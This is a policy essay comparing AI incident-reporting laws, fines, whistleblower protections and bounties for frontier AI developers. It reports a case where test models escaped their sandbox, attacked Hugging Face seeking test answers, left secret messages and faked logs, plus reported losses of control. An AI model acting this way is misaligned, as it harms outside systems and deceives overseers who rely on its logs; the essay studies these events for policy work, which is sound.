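AI developers have mostly regulated themselves, but California and the European Union now require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to an authority, and New York will do so from January 2027. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for models with "systemic risk", which are general-purpose models powerful enough to cause large-scale harm.

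| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers of frontier models | Companies that supply the system | Companies that supply the model |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 if critical infrastructure fails | "Without undue delay" |
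| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | National market surveillance authority | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by each member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
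| Duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |

### Companies must report, but their staff need not

All four duties fall on companies. None of these laws requires an individual engineer to tell the government anything, so an engineer who sees an incident and keeps quiet has not broken a reporting duty. The EU also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to report. A hospital that identifies a serious incident with a diagnostic system must tell the supplier and then the authorities, but the nurse who noticed it has no such duty.

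The report is short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally at the time, according to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the statute. IRMI lists the same four items for New York. Filling this in might take an afternoon. The larger burdens are the investigation, the publicity and whatever the authority does next.

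California's penalty is small by comparison. Only large developers can be fined, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The maximum fine of $1 million is therefore less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of being caught, its expected fine for one missed report would be at most $100,000. An earlier version of the bill allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

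Smaller developers of frontier models must report too, but the law sets no fine for them if they don't. Their position is similar to that of the witnesses in Schmolke and Utikal's experiment who were told to report but faced no penalty if they didn't, except that a start-up has far more to lose by reporting.

The EU's fines for the most powerful models are much larger. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million.

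### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

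OpenAI did not have to report this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
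- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and no one has suggested damage on that scale.

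It is less clear whether the incident fell under the deception category. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking, though KQED reads the law as excluding that kind of evaluation too. The state would still have needed to decide that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it can usually find a reason to conclude that no report is due.

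Legislators deliberately narrowed California's law. The Assembly committee's analysis records that amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". So if thieves copied the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, the developer would have no duty to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Congressman Moran's federal bill would make the theft itself reportable. New York's law probably has the same gap as California's, because legislators amended it in March 2026 to match, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

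California may soon widen its definition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies' November recommendations, which are not yet law, include wider incident reporting and a power to order the emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

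### Europe's wider definition and its delay

The EU's definition of a serious incident covers a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It has no threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. A recruitment system that illegally rejected applicants because of their ethnicity could qualify even if nobody was physically hurt.

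Few companies have to apply this definition yet. The first major amendment to the AI Act, which came into force in summer 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Until those dates, the duty to report incidents with these systems has no practical effect.

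The amendment did not postpone the duty for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. "Without undue delay" is vague, but a voluntary code of practice for developers sets specific deadlines. Signatories should send an initial report within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face looks much closer to the code's five-day category than to anything in SB 53. It would still have to be a serious incident under the Act, though, and one of the models involved had not been released.

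### Other states and Congress

Illinois has passed a similar law. According to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), it is the first state to require annual audits of frontier models by independent third parties. Auditors might find incidents that a developer failed to report, which would raise the chance of discovery without payment to insiders.

Congress has passed no equivalent. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would require the largest developers to report critical incidents to federal regulators. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) puts the penalty at up to $1 million a day. At that rate, a developer that reported 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. But the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, so California's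 reporting duty might disappear before the federal one was working. In November, Trahan was reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would override only weaker state laws and would require reports of more kinds of incident. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

### What authorities have received so far

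It is not publicly known whether any developer has filed an incident report under SB 53. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received any. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow gave no number but said that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic and that OpenAI's incident fell below the threshold. Bauer-Kahan concluded that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

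The first official figures should come in a report that the Office of Emergency Services must send to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on the incidents it has reviewed, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no incident met the threshold, that developers had not reported some that did, or that they had not looked for any. The law exempts the incident reports from California's public records act, so they will stay confidential.

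The public has learned a good deal from disclosures that no law required and nobody paid for. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the same hearing that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Meta later disclosed incidents as well.

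But companies decide how much to disclose voluntarily. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mission Local reports that the two groups could examine only an 18-day period, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards and response had been adequate.

In a lawsuit filed in November, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had said publicly (KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the figure is right, SB 53 may have required few or none of those incidents to be reported. Paying developers for required reports would not have revealed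 the incidents that the law didn't cover.

The suit may also discourage later disclosures. It seeks damages and draws partly on what OpenAI had published about itself, so some lawyers may advise other developers to publish less. In the earlier reporting condition, the lawsuit raises *C*, the cost of reporting, for every company considering voluntary disclosure.

### Which staff the laws protect

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report dangers, and lets those employees sue, but it protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher is covered, but an engineer who maintains the servers and notices an agent on the open internet is probably not, and neither is a contractor, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. The danger must also be specific and substantial and arise from a catastrophic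 risk, unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. Other Californian employees can rely on an older state law that protects people who report suspected violations of the law, but it doesn't help much when the law did not require the company to report the incident.

Developers and members of the public can both submit incident reports confidentially through the state's portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But SB 53's protection covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and does not name the office that runs the portal. An employee considering a report there would be wise to see a lawyer first.

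New York's law has no whistleblower protections, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, including employees, contractors and job applicants.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap in the United States. According to The Legal 500, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. It would cover reports of violations of federal law, weaknesses that might let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The last category matters most here because it would protect someone who revealed an incident that the company had no duty to report.

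The bill has supporters in both parties but has moved slowly. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### What anyone can be paid

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act do not pay anyone for a report, whether through a fee to developers or a share of a penalty to insiders.

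The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not change this, because its payments would depend on retaliation and not on the value of the information reported. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, double the lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. If a company dismissed an engineer who earned $400,000 a year, and the engineer won reinstatement 18 months later, the company would owe double the $600,000 in lost pay, or $1.2 million, plus interest. An engineer who reported the same danger and did not suffer retaliation would receive nothing.

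Some insiders could claim awards under programmes that Congress designed for other purposes. For example, a tip to the SEC might earn an award if a developer hid an incident from investors. New York City's pending bill is the clearest proposal for awards specific to AI.

A federal proposal on AI chips comes close to the model in car-safety law. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal exports of advanced chips 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learn their chips have been diverted. If Congress passed both, exporters would have an unpaid duty to report, and their staff could earn awards for exposing illegal exports. Neither bill deals with safety incidents. In November, lawmakers were trying to add language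 from the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The awards bill is not among the four chip bills that Lau and colleagues name in that effort.

AI companies pay for some safety information. OpenAI has run a bug bounty, which pays for reports of security flaws, since 2023, and in 2025 it raised the top payment from $20,000 to $100,000. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, and later $25,000, for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many dangerous topics at once. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could get GPT-5 to answer all ten of its test questions on biological and chemical dangers with a single prompt.

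These bounties reward outsiders who have no duty to find or report flaws, so the objections to paying people for what the law already requires don't apply. They are some evidence that money attracts people who can find problems. But the company chooses which flaws it will pay for, and the reports go to the company rather than a regulator. OpenAI required participants in its GPT-5 bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under SB 53, a jailbreak that has hurt nobody is not a critical safety incident, so a company can pay $25,000 to learn about a dangerous flaw and have no duty to tell the state.

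## Whether to pay AI developers or their staff

A legislature that decided to pay for AI incident reports could copy the British doctors' fee, the SEC's awards or the discounts that the Environmental Protection Agency gives to companies that report their own violations. Putting rough figures into the reporting condition, *R* + *M* + *pF* > *C*, helps to compare these options. For a large developer in California, the expected fine, *pF*, is at most $100,000 if the chance of discovery is one in ten. The cost of reporting, *C*, could be many times larger if a report leads to lawsuits and lost customers. The calculation is different for the engineer who noticed the incident, who has no duty to report it and could lose their job for doing so.

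### Cash for developers

A fee could work for a developer that has nothing to hide but doesn't bother to report. Suppose a start-up notices that its model has opened customer files it had no permission to read, fixes the problem the same afternoon and doesn't report it. SB 53 sets no fine for smaller developers and probably doesn't require a report of an event that hurt nobody. If the state paid $2,000 for a completed form, it would hear about some of these near misses. The closest evidence is the Swedish trial in which reports of drug reactions rose after one county promised doctors lottery tickets. Like the start-up, those doctors had little to lose by reporting except time.

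The trial is a poor guide to how large developers would respond to payment. Suppose disclosing a break-in would cost a company $20 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts. If the company expected a fine of $100,000 for not reporting and had no moral motive to report, it would need a payment of $19.9 million to do so. Payments of a few thousand dollars would go almost entirely to companies that were going to report anyway.

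Developers can also create reportable events whenever they like, which doctors can't. A company that earned a fee for each near miss could run thousands of tests overnight and report every odd result. Even an honest company would have to decide how to count incidents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a developer could report that as one incident or as 700.

Crowding out seems a smaller worry for companies than for doctors. Still, developers sometimes disclose incidents without being paid, as Anthropic did, and they might hold such disclosures back while a legislature debated a fee. The case for paying large developers is weak, but a capped fee for near-miss reports from small developers is probably worth trying in one state.

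### Lighter penalties and legal shelter

Lighter penalties cost the government no cash up front, and legal protection can reduce losses that no fee would cover. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) studies India, which has no general AI law. It notes that telecoms operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures because the information is commercially sensitive and could damage their reputations. It proposes requiring operators to report high-risk failures to an existing government body, with incentives to share information and anonymous data. Anonymity would help less with frontier AI, because so few companies train the largest models that a journalist could often guess which one had the incident.

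Protection from liability would address the fear of lawsuits more directly. California's suit against OpenAI gives developers some reason for that fear. A legislature could forbid anyone to use a promptly filed incident report as evidence against the developer, but let them prove the same facts from other sources. Hugging Face could still sue over a break-in, but it could not rely on what the developer had told the state. The protection should not cover late or misleading reports, or a company could wait to report until the incident seemed likely to be discovered.

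The closest evidence comes from the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which drew reports of mostly minor violations and worked better where inspectors had recently visited. California does not require outside audits of AI developers, so developers there have less reason to expect someone else to find an incident first. Offering only shelter from penalties would probably bring in more small incidents than embarrassing ones.

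Reducing a fine is useful only if the full fine is large. A 75% reduction, like the one in the Audit Policy, would save a developer at most $750,000 per violation in California. The same reduction could save a company with €10 billion in turnover €225 million under the EU's rules for the most powerful models.

Daily fines, like the $1 million a day in the draft Great American AI Act, can discourage late reporting. A developer that realises on day 30 that it should have reported an incident may owe $30 million if it confesses. If it stays silent and has a one in ten chance of discovery on day 100, its expected fine is $10 million. To get a confession from a company that cares only about money, the government would have to cut the $30 million fine by at least two-thirds.

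The Department of Justice gives companies 120 days to confess, but only if they come forward before the department contacts them. An AI law could copy that condition with a much shorter period, since an agent loose on the internet can do a lot of harm in 120 days.

### A share of the fine for staff

Beri and Baker propose an office for the whole AI industry that would take tips, investigate them and pay informants a percentage of any sanction. They start from the 10% to 30% that the SEC pays and would go higher unless the sanctions are very large. They argue that breaking an AI rule may be extremely profitable and that informants may give up lucrative careers. They cite Givati's 2016 model to argue that awards should rise with how much the informant loses by reporting. In that model the best award doesn't rise steadily with the loss, so Givati's 2017 paper supports them better.

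Besides money, their plan includes anonymous tips, mandatory training so that staff know the office exists, and advice for people unsure whether they have seen a violation. They warn against introducing very high fines and awards all at once, because companies might use a generous programme as an argument against audits. They know of only one other paper on designing whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and describe it as more theoretical than their own.

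Beri and Baker discuss crowding out only briefly. They accept that it matters, since most of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have a moral motive, and they note that Wallmeier found conflicting experimental evidence. They conclude that the benefits of awards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. The evidence may conflict partly because the effect of payment depends on whom the report hurts, as the Californian and Afghan experiments suggested. An engineer who reveals that a company missed its deadline is closer to the Californian case, because the company pays the fine. Naming the person who switched off a safeguard is closer to the Afghan case, because it could hurt that person in an industry that Beri and Baker call "relatively tight-knit".

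The best field evidence for awards comes from fraud, where the law is well established and recoveries can be large. An AI award would raise *p*, the chance of discovery, only for events that the law requires companies to report, so nobody could have earned one for telling California about the Hugging Face break-in.

### What an engineer would risk

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the bill of that name, uses employees' own reports to put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. The table compares that pay with what a 10% to 30% award would be worth under several laws, none of which offers such an award.

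| Law | Largest fine | Award of 10% to 30% | Years of pay at $557,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 to $300,000 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| New York, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 to $900,000 | 0.5 to 1.6 |
| US draft, report 30 days late | $30 million | $3 million to $9 million | 5 to 16 |
| EU, company with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €30 million to €90 million | Decades |

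Suppose a Californian engineer sees a one in four chance that reporting will lead to dismissal, about the rate in Beri and Baker's cases, and would need a year to find an equivalent job. The expected loss is then about $139,000. If the tip has a one in three chance of leading to the maximum fine, the expected award is $33,000 at the lowest award rate (10%) and $100,000 at the highest (30%), so the engineer loses on average either way. Breaking even would require a fine of about $4.2 million at the lowest rate or $1.4 million at the highest.

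This calculation leaves out equity the engineer already holds. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. If the engineer stood to lose that as well, the expected loss would be about $640,000, and a 30% award would break even only with a fine of about $6.4 million. The $10 million maximum in an earlier version of California's bill would have been enough for a 30% award but not for a 10% one.

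An engineer who reports an incident can lose money even with anonymity and protection from retaliation, because the news may lower the value of their shares in the company. If it takes 5% off the company's value, someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000, as much as the smallest Californian award.

These calculations assume that the engineer cares only about money, and Kokotajlo plainly didn't. Someone with a strong moral motive may need only enough compensation to make reporting bearable, but California's fine is too small to provide even that reliably. The usual rules would make matters worse. The SEC's and NHTSA's programmes pay only when sanctions exceed $1 million, which is exactly California's maximum for one violation. A programme with the same threshold would pay nothing for exposing a single missed report and, if Berger and colleagues are right, might even discourage staff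 from exposing one.

The European figures, by contrast, are too high. An award of €90 million is far more than anyone needs to make up for a lost career, and it would give an insider a strong reason to delay reporting while a case grows. A cap of a few million euros would mostly solve this.

### A fund with fixed awards

A government could instead pay fixed sums from a fund, as the US Justice Department now does for tips about fraud against federal programmes. The Treasury is committing $25 million to the scheme, according to Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions* (2026). The scheme sets no minimum loss from the fraud, and the department pays once it has filed charges and made them public. The maximum award of $30,000 is less than three weeks' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, so an AI fund would have to pay much more. At $500,000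 each, $25 million would pay for 50 awards.

Fixed awards would not depend on the size of the fine or on how keen the government is to impose one. That matters now because Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes reduced enforcement by the SEC and the Justice Department alongside lower awards. A fund could also pay within months of confirming a tip, whereas Kim Gwang-ho waited five years. And it could reward reports of near misses, for which a percentage award would pay nothing because there is no fine.

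The main danger is collusion, which is why Beri and Baker would keep every award below the sanction. A $500,000 award breaks that rule whenever the developer faces a smaller fine or none. A large company is unlikely to stage a breach for the money, but the founder of a struggling start-up might do so with a friend on the staff. Yet small developers that face no fine are among those for which a fund would be most useful. Paying less for reports about small developers and prosecuting staged incidents would reduce the risk.

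Informants also have to believe that the government will pay. President Trump said that successful fraud whistleblowers would receive 1% of any fraud they reported, and that he would decide who got paid, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026). On a $100 million fraud, that would be $1 million, more than 30 times the programme's maximum. That promise is not a good enough reason to give up a $557,000 job. The statute creating an AI fund would need to set the amounts and conditions of payment and give informants a right of appeal.

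### Deciding which events earn money

The bills to reward tips about smuggled AI chips follow the SEC's model, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*, perhaps partly because an illegal export is fairly easy to define. Loss of control over an AI system is much harder to define. Agarwal and Nene's definition of a telecoms AI incident includes "the introduction of bias, vulnerabilities, or unpredictable outcomes in automated processes". They want a definition this broad because the EU's requirement of "serious and irreversible disruption" would exclude a network that slowly gets worse as its model goes out of date.

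A broad definition of an incident is reasonable for an unpaid duty, where an unnecessary report only wastes some time. If a report could earn $500,000, almost any strange output could become a claim. A legislature could use two definitions, requiring companies to report a long list of events but paying insiders only for reports of hidden incidents of a few serious kinds, such as stolen model weights or an agent that reached outside systems without permission. The Swedish lottery tickets did not obviously attract trivial reports, but they were worth very little.

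If a company had no duty to report a near miss, it did nothing wrong by keeping quiet, and a large award to an insider who revealed it would look like payment for breaching confidentiality. In such cases, a fund could pay a smaller sum, and only if the company had failed to fix the problem after an internal report.

### Safety staff and people who caused the incident

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Award rules like the SEC's normally exclude people whose main job is compliance or internal audit. If California added the SEC's rule to SB 53, officials could easily treat safety researchers as compliance staff. The researchers would still be protected but usually couldn't get an award. A server engineer could claim an award but would probably have no protection under SB 53.

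Excluding safety staff altogether would be a mistake, because they are often the first to see an incident. The old worry was that auditors would hide evidence from their superiors to sell it. The Justice Department's programme addresses this with a 120-day wait like the SEC's. An AI law could use its own reporting deadline instead. A Californian safety researcher who told a manager about an incident could become eligible for a reward on the sixteenth day if the company had not filed its report. The company would have had its full 15 days, and the researcher would gain nothing by hiding the incident from the manager.

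Some informants will have helped to cause the incident they report. Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were complicit in the wrongdoing, so a complete ban on paying such people would lose some valuable witnesses. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026) explains that the Justice Department refuses to pay anyone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime, though it may make exceptions for the least culpable.

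That test was written for fraud and suits AI poorly, because AI incidents often start with an honest mistake. In the cases Anthropic found, somebody had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. That person may know more about the incident than anyone else, and shame already gives them a reason to keep quiet. NHTSA's rule, which excludes people who deliberately caused the breach, is a better model. It would still deny a reward to an engineer who opened a connection on purpose and then reported it. For people who cause incidents by accident, immunity from dismissal in return for a prompt report might be more useful than money, and it wouldn't reward the mistake.

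### Weak tips and trade secrets

The SEC's programme has only 30 to 50 employees to sift tips, according to research that Beri and Baker cite. It received 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, which is 500 to 830 for each employee, or two to three every working day. An AI office would probably start with fewer staff. Anyone can now use a chatbot to write a convincing account of a dangerous model, and a fund that paid $500,000 would encourage people to try.

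Beri and Baker reply that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to fines. If they rarely do, companies still gain by obeying the law. That is right about companies' incentives, but investigators' time matters too, as the wary prosecutors in Mechtenberg and colleagues' study showed. Paying only for confirmed tips would help, as would asking informants for details an outsider could not invent, such as the time of the event, the system's name and the location of the logs. Beri and Baker separately recommend more staff than earlier programmes had.

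To prove an incident, an insider may want to hand over logs, code or internal test results. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act limits this risk by protecting reports of danger only when staff make them to suitable officials or inside the company. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, also think a law can protect staff without exposing trade secrets.

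Awards make the problem somewhat worse, because more documents make a claim stronger. An award rule could refuse payment to anyone who gave the same material to a competitor, or who copied model weights, which no investigator needs in order to establish that an incident happened. The office would also need good security, because a collection of tips about the weaknesses of every major AI model would attract spies.

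### Bonuses inside the company

An employer can pay staff to report incidents and near misses to it, whether or not the law requires those events to be reported. A $5,000 bonus is trivial for a large developer and could reveal a fault weeks before anyone thought of going to a regulator. The closest precedent is bonuses for reporting hazards, which the workplace safety regulator allows, though its approval doesn't show how well they work. Beri and Baker found that five of their 30 whistleblowers had hoped for some financial gain from their own organisation, which shows only that some whistleblowers have this motive.

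Equity gives staff a reason not to report, much like the bonus for an injury-free month. Everyone with shares in an AI company has a small financial interest in keeping bad news private, and colleagues may make that clear to an engineer who is thinking of reporting.

A company may also not want to learn of incidents. If a legal reporting deadline runs from discovery, a bonus that brings an incident to a manager's attention also starts that deadline. A law could make ignorance less attractive by requiring developers to keep a register of internal reports, including those they decided not to pass on, and to show it to auditors. Without the register, a company could pay for information and then withhold it.

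Red-teamers need different treatment because their job is to attack a model and find its flaws, so a bonus for each flaw would pay them twice for the same work. It might also lead them to file ten easy findings instead of spending a month on a hard one. The company could reserve bonuses for staff outside the safety teams.

### Outside evaluators

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes how bounties for security flaws have attracted huge numbers of volunteer researchers and pay out millions of dollars a year. Google's bounty covers attempts to extract a model's weights. Anthropic's bounty for safety flaws was open only to invited participants. These bounties mostly reward people for discovering flaws, but an authority also needs to hear about incidents that have already happened.

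Beri and Baker doubt that auditors should receive the same awards as other informants, because auditors already have strong reasons to find and report wrongdoing. This is convincing for an auditor who works for the government, as Harold Fine did. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for work also has a reason to keep the developer happy. Sayidali and colleagues point out that companies can cut off outside testers' access, including when a tester finds something inconvenient. Many of these testers are unpaid, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not cover them.

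A regular fee from someone other than the developer would probably help evaluators more than a chance of an award. The government could charge developers a levy, choose the evaluator and pay for the work regardless of the findings. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Commerce Department official license independent verifiers and receive incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A verifier that hid an incident from that official would risk its licence. Congress could go further and require verifiers to report what they find. A voluntariness requirement like the SEC's would then make them ineligible for awards.

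Independent researchers without a contract need legal protection first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which are rules that protect outside evaluators who test in good faith. A bounty should pay researchers for showing that an attack works in a test environment, but not for carrying it out on a live system, because paying for live attacks could cause incidents.

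### Protection without payment

Most groups that campaign for AI whistleblowers ask for protection, not awards. The National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project, among others, endorse the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to The Legal 500. Bullock and Arnold argue that such a law burdens companies very little, since they can comply by not punishing whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* adds that even some usual opponents of AI regulation have accepted whistleblower protections. Awards are more contentious. The US Chamber of Commerce, for example, has objected to New York's "bounty" provisions.

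Protection also fits what insiders have asked for. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risks. They complained about confidentiality agreements and about laws that protect only people who report illegal conduct. People who sign open letters have unusually strong motives, though, so the letter is weak evidence about colleagues who kept quiet. Stronger protection also did not raise the share of corporate frauds that employees exposed.

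Gitau and colleagues note that the bill's protection for reporting illegal conduct covers only federal law, so an engineer who told California that a company had missed its SB 53 deadline might have no federal protection unless the incident also posed a serious danger. Even then, the engineer would have to show that the company had failed to respond appropriately, and Gitau and colleagues fear that an employer could use any cosmetic response as a defence. They would delete that condition and extend the protection to reports of violations of state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit an incident report confidentially, but it contains no whistleblower protection, according to *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*.

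Equity is the hardest loss to restore. The bill would provide double back pay, but courts have not settled whether that includes shares that a dismissed employee had yet to receive. If it doesn't, an engineer whose pay is 44% to 57% equity would recover between 86% and 112% of normal pay, so the doubling would roughly replace the missing shares and leave little or nothing to compensate for the disruption. Gitau and colleagues want the law to mention equity. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $100 million, which is 100 times California's maximum fine for failing to report the incident.

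Reporting can also harm staff in ways unrelated to pay. Many AI engineers are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer, so losing their job could force them to leave the country years before an award arrives. Gitau and colleagues would let these workers stay and work for up to two years, with renewals, while their complaints continue. Sayidali and colleagues would ban companies from imposing gagging agreements, as the SEC does, because staff who don't know that an agreement is unenforceable will obey it.

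Protection carries the least risk of crowding out, because it offers no money for the report itself. It lowers *C* for the insider without changing *M*. But it does have some of the effects of a reward. In Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment, less productive employees made many unfounded reports to avoid dismissal, and an AI engineer who expects to lose a job could do the same. Gitau and colleagues would presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise, which would make the tactic more attractive. Requiring a reasonable belief in the danger, as the bill does, limits unfounded reports without making honest staff wait for proof.

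The campaigners may not oppose payment. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a dismissed whistleblower's shares could vest early, and compare the resulting incentive to the SEC's bounties. The payment would be larger for employees with more at stake, and the company would pay it however small the fine was. But only people who had suffered retaliation would receive it, so an engineer whose employer behaved well would get nothing for the same report.

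Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, worries in *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* that relying on individuals to come forward may reduce the pressure to regulate AI properly. For example, a legislature could offer whistleblowers protection, or even awards, without widening a narrow definition of an incident like California's.
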